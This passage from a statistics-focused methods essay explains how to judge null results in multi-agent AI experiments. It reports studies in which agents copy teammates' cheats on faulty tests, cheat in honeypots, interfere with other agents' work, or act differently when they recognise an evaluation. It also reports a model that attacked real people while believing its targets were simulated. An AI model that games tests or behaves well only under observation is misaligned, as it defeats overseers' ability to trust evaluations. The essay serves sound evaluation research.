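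A null result can also come from a treatment that was too weak. Vaid's agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. A researcher who used only the experimenters' cheats might have reported that copying is rare.

### What Vaid's experiments found

These comparisons come from a series of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed each experiment's design, sample size and predictions before running it. The instructions always forbade cheating on the tests and allowed the agent to stop by writing ABORT and explaining what was wrong.

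Most of the series, including the central result (94% cheating after an accepted cheat), used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models Vaid tested and in two small open-weight models. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra.

Vaid then changed one feature of the record at a time. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also reported that auditors had overturned the acceptance. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results still cheated. So approval matters, but agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat. The habit also carried over to a second problem with an empty record. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on that problem, compared with 32% for those that hadn't.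 When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Several null results in the series are easier to interpret because a related condition did have an effect. When the cheater recommended the cheat in a chat message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. An honest agent's warning in the same chat cut the number to 18. The warning serves as a positive control because it shows that the agents were reading the chat. They could already see the cheat, and the recommendation had no further effect.

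In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Even with that many agents, this null result can't show whether they resisted the cheat or whether the problem would never have tempted them. Running the same problem with a cheat marked as accepted, which led agents to cheat almost every time elsewhere, would help distinguish the two explanations.

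Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Vaid argues that inability is unlikely to explain this, because the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. This is a much better null result than the near-zero rates for most of the open-weight models in Hu and colleagues' first experiment. The model understood the task well enough to find the flaw, could not pass honestly, and took the alternative to cheating that the instructions offered. The other models serve as positive controls, showing that the record, the tasks and the scoring worked.

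They can't serve as controls for what was particular to Opus 5.5. An agent can discover a faulty test by running it, so the 84 reports don't prove that the model opened its teammates' record. Checking that would require the tool logs. The two studies also rank the developers in different orders. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied heavily and an OpenAI model hardly copied at all. Vaid's null result is good evidence about one model facing one kind of cheat under an explicit rule, but it doesn't support conclusions about Claude models in general.

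### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may pass all of these checks and still behave well only because it has worked out that it is in an experiment. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Like an unopened file, it makes the measured effect smaller.

Suppose again that seeing a cheat raises rule-breaking from 10% to 40%, but only in agents that believe the situation is real. Agents that recognise a test break the rule 2% of the time, whether or not they see a cheat. If 80% of agents in each arm recognise the test, the rates are 3.6% in the control arm and 9.6% in the exposed arm, so the measured effect shrinks from 30 points to 6. If the planted cheat itself reveals the test, so that no agents recognise it in the control arm but 80% do in the exposed arm, the rates are 10% and 9.6%, and the measured effect disappears.

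Some current models do respond to such cues. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick test using a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the test "very tentative". Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the author's other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

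Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of cases on the same set of honeypots, so its clean record in Vaid's experiments doesn't mean that it never cheats. Vaid's main text reports no check for whether the models recognised the test, and a model could well take a programming puzzle with an impossible test and an ABORT option for an exam. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's audits linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 36% of transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. But cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

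A model's belief that its situation isn't real can go with more harm as well as less. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the evaluation it was working on, often reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The kind of test a model thinks it faces may also matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning framed them as a test of ability than when it framed them as a test of safety. A multi-agent coding task looks more like a test of ability, so noticing that it is a test might even encourage agents to pass by any means.

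*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found limited effects on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made another model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. These experiments cover only recognition that a model puts into words, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases where the model behaved well and never wrote that it was being tested, but readings of its internal activity indicated that it thought so. In other cases it apparently thought it was being tested and broke the rules anyway.

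Searching the agents' reasoning for the word "test" is therefore a poor check. Sorting runs by whether the agent mentioned a test is worse, because it repeats the mistake of comparing agents that chose to open a file with agents that didn't. Randomly adding a line such as peralice's to half the runs in each arm avoids this problem, and it works well when agents misbehave often enough that the rate has room to fall. It is much less useful after a null result, because if the agents have already recognised the test, telling them about it changes nothing, and they look the same as agents that don't care whether they are being tested.

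After a null result, researchers need to make the agents less suspicious, either by using more realistic tasks or by intervening inside the model. Ivanov quotes a report in which Anthropic suppressed one internal representation of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Apollo, an outside evaluator, had found nothing egregious in the same model, but it had seen so much test awareness that it didn't consider that result much evidence either way.

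*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The trained model serves as a positive control for the adjustment. If researchers apply the same adjustment in a multi-agent experiment and still get a null result, they have much better reason to believe it. However, this takes access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most of the models that companies deploy in teams.

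## Checking that the outcome measure could register the effect

If an agent copies a teammate's cheat but the researchers' measure misses it, the results won't change. That measure is usually a classifier, a program that checks the record of a run for violations of the rule. Some classifiers search for keywords or edited files. Others are language models, often called judges, given a written description of the violation. A classifier's error rates follow from its sensitivity, which is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of clean runs it leaves unflagged.

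### How misclassification shrinks a difference

Suppose a share *r* of the runs contain a violation. A classifier with sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp* correctly flags *Se* × *r* of all runs and wrongly flags (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *r*). Adding these and collecting the terms in *r* gives the rate that researchers observe, a result that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language-model judges:

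observed rate = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × *r* + (1 − *Sp*)

If the classifier errs equally often in both arms, the last term is the same in both and drops out when the researchers subtract one rate from the other:

observed difference = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × true difference

Statisticians call the multiplier Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags clean runs at the same rate as violations.

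Suppose the true rates of rule-breaking in the invented experiment are 10% and 30%, and the script has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. The script then flags 10.5% and 21.5% of the runs. The measured effect is 11 points instead of 20 because the script's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.55. Detecting the effect takes nearly three times as many runs as it would with a perfect script.

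| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Observed rates | Observed difference | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% and 30% | 20 points | about 62 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 10.5% and 21.5% | 11 points | about 174 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 6% and 18% | 12 points | about 114 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 26% and 38% | 12 points | about 236 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 46% and 58% | 12 points | about 271 |

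The last three classifiers shrink the effect equally, but the one that never misses a violation requires more than twice as many runs as the one that never gives a false alarm. Most runs here are clean, so false alarms add a lot of noise to both arms. A strict classifier that misses many violations can therefore be better than a lenient one for comparing two arms. Misses matter more when the classifier flags no violations, because ruling out the same violation rate takes more clean transcripts if the classifier catches only half of the violations.

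*Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* gives a medical example, a trial with 2,512 patients that used software to find the outcome in their records. With perfect software, the trial would have had 80% power to detect a difference of 5.4 points. At 80% sensitivity and specificity, the smallest detectable difference rose to a little under 10 points.

This loss compounds any loss from non-exposure. If 40% of agents open the file and J is 0.55, a 30-point effect appears as 0.4 × 0.55 × 30 = 6.6 points.

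Researchers who know J can divide the observed difference by it, which turns the 11 points back into 20. As with the correction for non-exposure, the confidence interval widens by at least the same factor. The corrected interval is still worth reporting after a null result because it shows how large an effect the data can't rule out.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. The models' errors hid real effects more often than they created false ones, with false negatives in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on model size.

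### When the errors differ between arms

The formula assumes that the classifier has the same error rates in both arms. This is doubtful when agents copy each other, because exposed agents may cheat in a different way. Suppose that agents who cheat on their own usually edit the test file, and the script catches 90% of violations in the control arm. Agents who copy their teammate instead write the expected answer into their code, so the script catches only 30% of violations in the exposed arm. If there are no false alarms, true violation rates of 10% in the control arm and 30% in the exposed arm would both be measured as 9%, hiding the effect.

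Random assignment balances the agents before the treatment, but *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) points out that randomization cannot remove bias from errors in measuring the outcome.

Unequal errors can even reverse an effect. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models judge biology answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the two judges' raw judgements put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of the judge's errors widened the false gap to 33 and 22 points.

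Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's errors separately for each model under comparison, which in a multi-agent experiment means for each arm. Similar values of J are reassuring but not sufficient, because two arms can have the same J but different specificities, and then the false alarms no longer cancel. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J between the two models, yet the raw judgements showed gaps of 4.6 and 3.8 points where the true gap was 0.3.

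### Validating a classifier

Keyword searches mostly fail by missing relevant passages. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a search for refusals in transcripts of a hacking exercise. Scanning for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few. When the researchers read the transcripts, they also found clear refusals with no obvious keywords, and the phrasing of refusals differed between generations of models. Language-model judges handle varied wording better, but some continued the task in the transcript instead of grading it.

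Researchers can measure a classifier's sensitivity by having people read a sample of transcripts, including some that it didn't flag. For example, a script might flag 100 of 1,000 runs. The researchers read 50 of the flagged runs and find 45 real violations, then read 100 of the 900 unflagged runs and find 5. Scaled up to all 1,000 runs, the script caught about 90 violations and missed about 45, so its sensitivity is about 67%. If the researchers had read only the flagged runs, they would know that 90% of the flags were right but not how many violations the script missed. Pooling the two samples without scaling them up would also mislead them, because the script caught 45 of the 50 violations in the samples, which would put its sensitivity at 90%.

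Most of the uncertainty about the script's sensitivity also comes from the 5 violations among the unflagged runs. The 95% interval for that 5% rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 47% to 86%. After a null result, extra reading time is best spent on a sample of unflagged runs from both arms, so that the researchers can see whether the script's errors differ between them.

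A classifier that catches nearly every fault can still be worse than one that misses more, if it also flags many sound cases. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares several sets of labels with a manual check of 50 customer-service tasks, 25 of which the human checkers judged to be faulty. GPT-5 caught 23 of the faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, for a J of 0.44. Amazon AGI's labels caught 20 and wrongly flagged 4, for a J of 0.64. The comparison is possible only because the checkers looked at every task, flagged or not.

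The readers should not know which arm a transcript came from or what the classifier decided. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that look for faults in tests of AI agents. Their human graders did not see the classifiers' output during development, but did see it when grading the final test set. Seeing the output helped them find faults they would have struggled to spot alone, but it also makes their agreement with the classifier less convincing. Graders can avoid this problem and still get the help by recording their own verdict before they see the classifier's.

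When violations are rare, a random sample may contain hardly any. Mohl and colleagues found few clear faults in their development transcripts, so they planted some. Planted violations work as a positive control for the classifier, but they can't replace a sample of real ones, because researchers tend to plant the kinds they have already thought of. Mohl and colleagues left the planted faults out of their final evaluation.

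The classifier should be final before anyone compares the arms. Baumann and colleagues could make 98.1% of the true effects in their data disappear by choosing among the models and a handful of prompts. A team that hopes for a null result could do this without noticing, by revising the classifier's prompt until the worrying difference disappears.

### Floors, ceilings and missing answers

Even with a perfect classifier, an experiment can miss an effect because a rate near 0% (a floor) can hardly fall and a rate near 100% (a ceiling) can hardly rise. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested whether agents would interfere with work assigned to another agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20 of 52 runs in the comparison condition and in all 52 in another condition, so the largest increase the experiment could measure was 32 runs. Kanchi lists this ceiling among the study's limitations.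 DeepSeek V3.2 went from 3 runs to 48, an increase of 45, but that doesn't show that it was more sensitive to the change, because Sonnet's rate had less room to rise.

Floor effects are a particular problem in tests of remedies. Kanchi also tested two defences and counted how often the other agent missed a deadline that it could have met. With Sonnet 4.5, this happened in 15 of 40 runs without a defence and in at most 1 of 40 with either defence. With GLM-5, it never happened, with or without a defence. The GLM-5 result isn't evidence against the defences, because there were no missed deadlines for them to prevent.

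A small pilot can find tasks on which the control rate leaves room for a change in the direction of interest. A graded score also helps because it can register effects that a pass rate misses. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, the pass rate alone would have given a null result with the nine robots, but the graded score showed an effect.

Zeros can also come from agents that did not answer. GLM-5 never interfered in two of Kanchi's conditions, but it returned empty text in 28% to 35% of its calls there. Kanchi describes those zeros as partly non-response, while noting that all the comparable conditions also gave zeros. But an agent can act through a tool without writing anything. Qwen3-Coder returned no text in more than 90% of its calls and still interfered in 3 of 10 runs in one condition. Researchers should therefore count missing actions as well as missing text.

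How the analysis treats missing answers can change the result. Suppose there are 100 runs per arm and 10 violations in the control arm. In the exposed arm, 30 runs return nothing and 10 of the other 70 contain a violation. The exposed arm's violation rate is 10%, the same as the control arm's, if the empty runs count as non-violations, but 14% if they are excluded.

- Counting the empty runs as good behaviour gives 10% in both arms, a perfect null.
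- Dropping them gives 14% against 10%.
- Counting them all as violations gives 40% against 10%.

The true value could lie anywhere between the first figure and the last. Cook and Zea (2019), in *Missing data and sensitivity analysis for binary data*, show that analysing only the complete cases can be seriously misleading, and that the problem grows with the size of the trial. More runs reduce the random error but not the bias, so a large study can produce a precise but wrong estimate. They recommend checking how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about the missing cases.

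Violations can also go uncounted when runs crash. A network outage and an expired login interrupted 50 of Kanchi's runs, and the software deleted each partial log before retrying. If an agent broke the rule before its run crashed, that violation may have been lost. Kanchi expects only a slight undercount and has since changed the software to keep the logs.

### Effects that cancel

Opposite effects can cancel out even in a large and precise experiment. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for the people they worked for. Each person had one preferred slot, which clashed with a booking in the other's calendar, and exactly one slot was acceptable to both. The first assistant negotiated fairly in the baseline arm, but in the persuasion arm the researchers told it to hold out for its preferred slot and persuade the other assistant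 to accept it. The first assistant scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting.

Persuasion changed most of the negotiations, but the gains and losses happened to cancel in the average score. The first assistant won its preferred slot in 36.3% of runs, up from 2.7%, and 34.9% of runs ended with no meeting, up from none. The average score changed by −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to +0.015. With thousands of runs and such a narrow interval, this is an excellent null result by the usual standards.

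The result also depended on which model was on the other side.

| Model being persuaded | First assistant wins its preferred slot, baseline → persuasion | No meeting, baseline → persuasion | Approximate change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 1% | 0% → 62% | −0.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% → 47% | 0% → 23% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8% → 62% | 0% → 19% | +0.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 offered the compromise slot in 94% of the persuasion runs but almost never conceded more, and the first assistant usually refused the compromise. The other two models often gave in. A company that deployed only one of these models would see a clear effect, but the direction of the effect would depend on the model.

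The cancellation results partly from the scoring. If a failed negotiation had scored 0.25 instead of 0, the same runs would have shown a gain of about 0.08. Neither score is wrong, but to see whether persuasion changes behaviour, readers need the separate shares of wins and breakdowns rather than a single number that combines them.

### Choosing breakdowns before seeing the data

Researchers should therefore look beyond the average, but they need to choose the breakdowns before they have the results. In most multi-agent experiments, it is worth planning to count violations, safe completions, inaction and missing answers separately, and to report results by model, especially the model that receives the message. If messages vary, results should also be split by their content, since good and reckless advice had opposite effects in Zhu's experiment. The same applies to tasks that differ in how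 much they tempt the agents. Researchers should state in the plan which direction they expect in each group and why.

Searching for subgroups after a null result can produce false positives. If researchers test 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level and the treatment has no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Baumann and colleagues list subgroup analysis among the choices people use for p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant.

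A null result also makes false cancellation easy to find. If the overall difference is zero and one half of the runs shows an increase, the other half has to show an equal decrease. Suppose each arm has 200 runs, split by something irrelevant, such as odd and even run numbers, and the true violation rate is 20% in both arms and both halves. The effects in the two halves will still differ by about 6 points on average, by chance. A researcher who tries enough splits will find one with a larger gap and a plausible explanation for it.

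A breakdown by group should compare the groups' effects with each other. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the effects differ, because they may be nearly the same size. Such comparisons need a lot of data. Smith and colleagues calculated that in their negotiation setting they could reliably detect effects of 6 to 7 points across all 18 pairs of models, but only effects of 24 to 25 points within a single pair, after allowing for the number of tests.

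If an unplanned split turns up something worrying, the team can run a new experiment on that subgroup, with the predicted direction of the effect and the classifier fixed beforehand. The new analysis should exclude the old runs, because they are the reason the team chose that subgroup.

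## How large an effect the sample could have missed

Even if every agent reads the message and the classifier makes no mistakes, an experiment with few runs can miss a real effect by chance. Researchers can calculate, ideally before the first run, how large an effect their sample would probably detect. After a null result, a reader can make the same calculation from the number of runs and the rate in the control arm.

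### Power with two rates

Suppose again that agents break the rule in 10% of control runs and 30% of exposed runs. A yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). With *n* independent runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

SE = √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result when the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies around the true one, and in 80% of experiments it falls no more than 0.84 standard errors short. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting *p*₂ − *p*₁ equal to 2.8 × SE and solving for *n* gives

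*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

In the example this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 59 runs per arm. (A common variant of the formula gives 62, the figure in the earlier table on classifiers.) Detecting an effect half as large, 10 points, takes about 196. The control rate matters too, because a yes-or-no outcome varies most when its probability is near 50%. Telling 40% from 60% takes about 94 runs per arm, although the difference is still 20 points. A one-sided test for an increase replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and needs only about 46 runs per arm in the original example. However, researchers have to choose it before they see the data, and it can't detect a protective effect.

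With ten runs per arm, the standard error is 17 points and the formula gives a power of about 21%. Even that is too optimistic, because the formula assumes the observed difference follows a bell curve, which fits counts this small poorly. Fisher's exact test doesn't need that approximation, and its power here is only about 6%. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 70 runs per arm.

Turning the calculation round gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that the experiment would detect with 80% power.

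| Runs per arm | Minimum detectable increase over a control rate of 10% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51 points |
| 20 | 36 points |
| 30 | 29 points |
| 59 | 20 points |
| 100 | 15 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 500 | 6 points |

The first row again understates the increase needed for detection. With ten runs per arm and Fisher's test, the rate would have to rise by about 67 percentage points.

These figures refer to the measured difference, which non-exposure and misclassification can make smaller than the effect of reading the file. Suppose 40% of agents open the file and the classifier has a J of 0.55, as in the earlier examples. For 59 runs per arm to give 80% power, reading the file would have to raise the rate of rule-breaking by 20 / (0.4 × 0.55), or about 91 percentage points. But a rate that starts at 10% can rise by only 90 points, so the experiment would fall just short of 80% power even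 if every agent that read the file broke the rule.

### What a count of zero rules out

When no run contains a violation, researchers can still put an upper bound on the true rate. If each independent run has a probability *p* of containing a violation, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

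The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs with a violation is 45% after five runs without one, 26% after ten and 22% after twelve. So even after ten runs without a violation, it is still quite possible that the true rate is one run in five.

For larger samples there is a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A hundred clean runs rule out rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. Vaid's count of no cheats among 155 agents rules out rates above about 1.9%, if the agents were independent. At ten runs, the shortcut gives 30% where the exact bound is 26%. (Software that reports a two-sided interval will give 31% for zero in ten, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.)

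If the classifier catches only 60% of violations, ten unflagged runs are compatible with a true rate of 26 / 0.6, or 43%.

Finding no violations in either arm is also weaker evidence that their violation rates are the same than it may seem. If neither arm has a violation in ten runs, the observed difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −28 to +28 percentage points.

### Why small experiments exaggerate the effects they find

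In an experiment with ten runs per arm, the smallest difference that can be significant under Fisher's test is 50 percentage points, for example 0 violations in one arm and 5 in the other. If the true effect is 20 points, every significant result therefore overstates it by a factor of at least 2.5. This happens even when the researchers make no mistake, because a result can only reach significance if the observed difference is, by chance, much larger than the true effect.

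Significant results overstate the true effect less as power grows. In the bell-curve approximation, the overstatement averages about 12% at 80% power, about 40% at 50% power, and more than 100% at 20% power.

Overestimating an effect in a small experiment can lead to null results in later ones. Suppose one small experiment finds a rise from 10% to 60%, and a second team plans to detect a rise of that size. By the sample-size formula, they need about 11 runs per arm. If the true rise is only 20 points, they have less than a 10% chance of a significant result, and they will probably report that the effect failed to replicate.

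A collection of only the significant results would overstate the harm. An average over all experiments doesn't have this bias, which is a good reason to publish null results with their estimates and counts.

### Agents in the same run

The formulas above use the number of independent runs, but multi-agent papers often report the number of agents, which is larger. Agents in the same run aren't independent because they read the same messages and build on the same files. A run may end with a dozen cases of cheating if one agent cheats early and the others see it, or with none if nobody cheats early.

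The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between runs. It is 1 if all the agents in a run behave alike, and 0 if runs differ no more than they would by chance. When 30% of agents break the rule overall, a ρ of 0.3 means that the underlying rate of rule-breaking varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

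Adding up *m* outcomes that each have variance σ² gives a total variance of *m*σ² if they are independent. If each pair also has a correlation of ρ, the *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms add *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ². The total is then *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], and the factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of agents by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = *km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], for *k* runs of *m* agents

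With 10 runs of 20 agents and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 200 agents count as about 30 independent agents.

| Runs | Agents per run | Total agents | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 23 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 105 |

Adding agents to the same runs soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of runs divided by ρ, which is 33 for ten runs. Spreading the same 200 agents over more runs helps a lot, but researchers who want to study large groups may not be able to do that. Vaid, for instance, used only 12 networks, each with thousands of agents, and calls a contrast between them low-powered.

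Treating dependent agents as independent makes false positives more likely and makes null results look more precise than they are. In an experiment with a design effect of 6.7, the true standard error is 2.6 times the one calculated by assuming independence. Researchers who used the smaller one would find a "significant" difference about 45% of the time when there was no effect. A null result would nearly always remain null after the correction, because wider intervals are even less likely to exclude zero. With 200 agents per arm, however, the minimum detectable effect would appear to be 10 points, but it is 29 points for the effective sample of 30.

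If none of the 200 agents breaks the rule, the upper bound on the violation rate, by the rule of three, is 1.5% for independent agents and roughly 10% for an effective sample of 30. The data can't show which bound is right, because ρ, the correlation between agents in the same run, can't be estimated when every outcome is the same. Researchers can take ρ from a pilot or another arm in which some agents did break the rule, or they can count runs instead of agents. Ten runs without a violation show only that the share of runs with any violation is probably below 26%.

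If exposed and control agents share a run, the exposed agents can influence the control agents and shrink the difference between the two groups. Assigning each run entirely to one arm avoids this.

The same mathematics applies to ordinary tests of language models, where several questions may share a text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced clustered standard errors, the usual remedy in the social sciences, to language model testing, where error bars of any kind were seldom reported. Clustered standard errors are calculated from the scores and allow for correlation within each group of questions. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 if the questions were independent, which is a design effect of more than 9. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in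 ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times as large as the unclustered one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

### Samples, runs, tasks and models

Researchers can repeat an experiment at several levels, and each kind of repetition supports a different claim.

| What the researchers repeat | What they learn more precisely |
|---|---|
| Samples of one agent's reply to a fixed prompt | How the agent behaves at that exact point |
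| Runs of the same group on the same task | How that group behaves on that task |
| Tasks | How the group behaves across tasks of that kind |
| Models | How far the result holds across models |

More data at one level can't make up for a shortage at the level below it in the table. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. This is the same ceiling on effective sample size, with ρ equal to one third.

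If all the runs use one model, that model's tendencies make the runs dependent when the claim is about AI agents in general, but not when it is about that model alone. For the general claim, the sample size is the number of models, which is usually small, and models from the same developer are unlikely to be independent. It is often better to report each model separately and make no claim about other models.

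Using the same tasks in both arms makes the comparison more precise, because a hard task tends to affect both arms in the same way. If the two arms' scores on a task are equally variable and have a correlation of *r*, comparing them task by task multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − *r*, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. The design effect above applies when each group of outcomes belongs entirely to one arm. When every group appears in both arms, the precision lost to grouping depends on how much the treatment's effect varies between groups.

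### Too few clusters

Clustered standard errors are imprecise when there are few clusters, because researchers have to estimate the variation between clusters from those few. With five runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation between runs is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value, even if the run averages are normally distributed. The usual clustered formulas also tend to underestimate the standard error when there are so few clusters.

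The simplest remedy is to calculate one average per run and compare the two arms with a t-test. To be significant at the 0.05 level, the difference must be at least 2.10 standard errors with ten runs per arm, 2.31 with five and 2.78 with three. A permutation test compares the actual split of runs between arms with every other possible split. It can't reach p = 0.05 with three runs per arm, the number in the side experiment by Zheng and colleagues. It needs at least four per arm, because eight runs can be split in 70 ways and the smallest two-sided p-value is then 2 in 70, or about 0.03.

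Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations follow a bell curve, so they can fail badly in small samples. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula for the standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the sample size. A result of 0 of 10 therefore gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues showed in 2025 that intervals based on the theorem are unreliable for evaluations with a few hundred items or fewer.

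Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect and its remedies on real evaluation results. One benchmark consists of mathematics problems built from templates, and problems from the same template differ only in details. Qiu repeatedly drew samples of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the average score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ρ for problems from the same template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. For software tasks from the same code repository, ρ was only about 0.04, so it is risky to borrow a value from a different kind of experiment.

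The textbook formula predicted that using 10 templates would multiply the spread by 2.8. The factor was 3.5 on data that Qiu had held back. The formula ignores the limited supply of templates. The 100-template samples used a large share of that supply, which made them unusually stable. When Qiu accounted for this, the prediction was almost exact.

Qiu also checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true score. With 10 templates, intervals that ignored the clustering contained it only about half the time. The cluster bootstrap, a standard alternative, redraws whole groups from the sample to see how much the average changes. Its intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but 85% with 10. For the software tasks, the rate fell from 91% with eight repositories to 53% with two. With one repository, the rate was zero, because every redraw returns the same repository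 and the average never changes.

The best remedy in Qiu's tests was to estimate ρ from other data and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98%, even for samples from one repository. Researchers running multi-agent experiments could estimate ρ from a pilot or an earlier experiment, as long as the agents and tasks are similar. The correction worked less well when the score was whether a model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts, with coverage as low as 76%. Whether at least one agent in a run broke the rule is a similar measure, so researchers should check the correction on their own data before applying it to that measure.

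### Simulating power in a market experiment

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) applies several of these ideas to a market experiment in which some of the predicted results were null. The experiment has no rule-breaking to count. Three AI agents trade a security that pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. Each agent has some private information, and the three agents' information together determines the answer. If trading works well, the final price should end up close to 0 or 1, whichever is right.

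Twelve teams traded in 1,772 markets in January 2026. The agents could post public comments in some markets but not in others. Galanis measured accuracy by the log error, which is minus the natural logarithm of the final price's implied probability for the correct answer. It is 0 for a perfect price, 0.69 for a price of 50%, and as high as 34.5 for a price that puts all the probability on the wrong answer.

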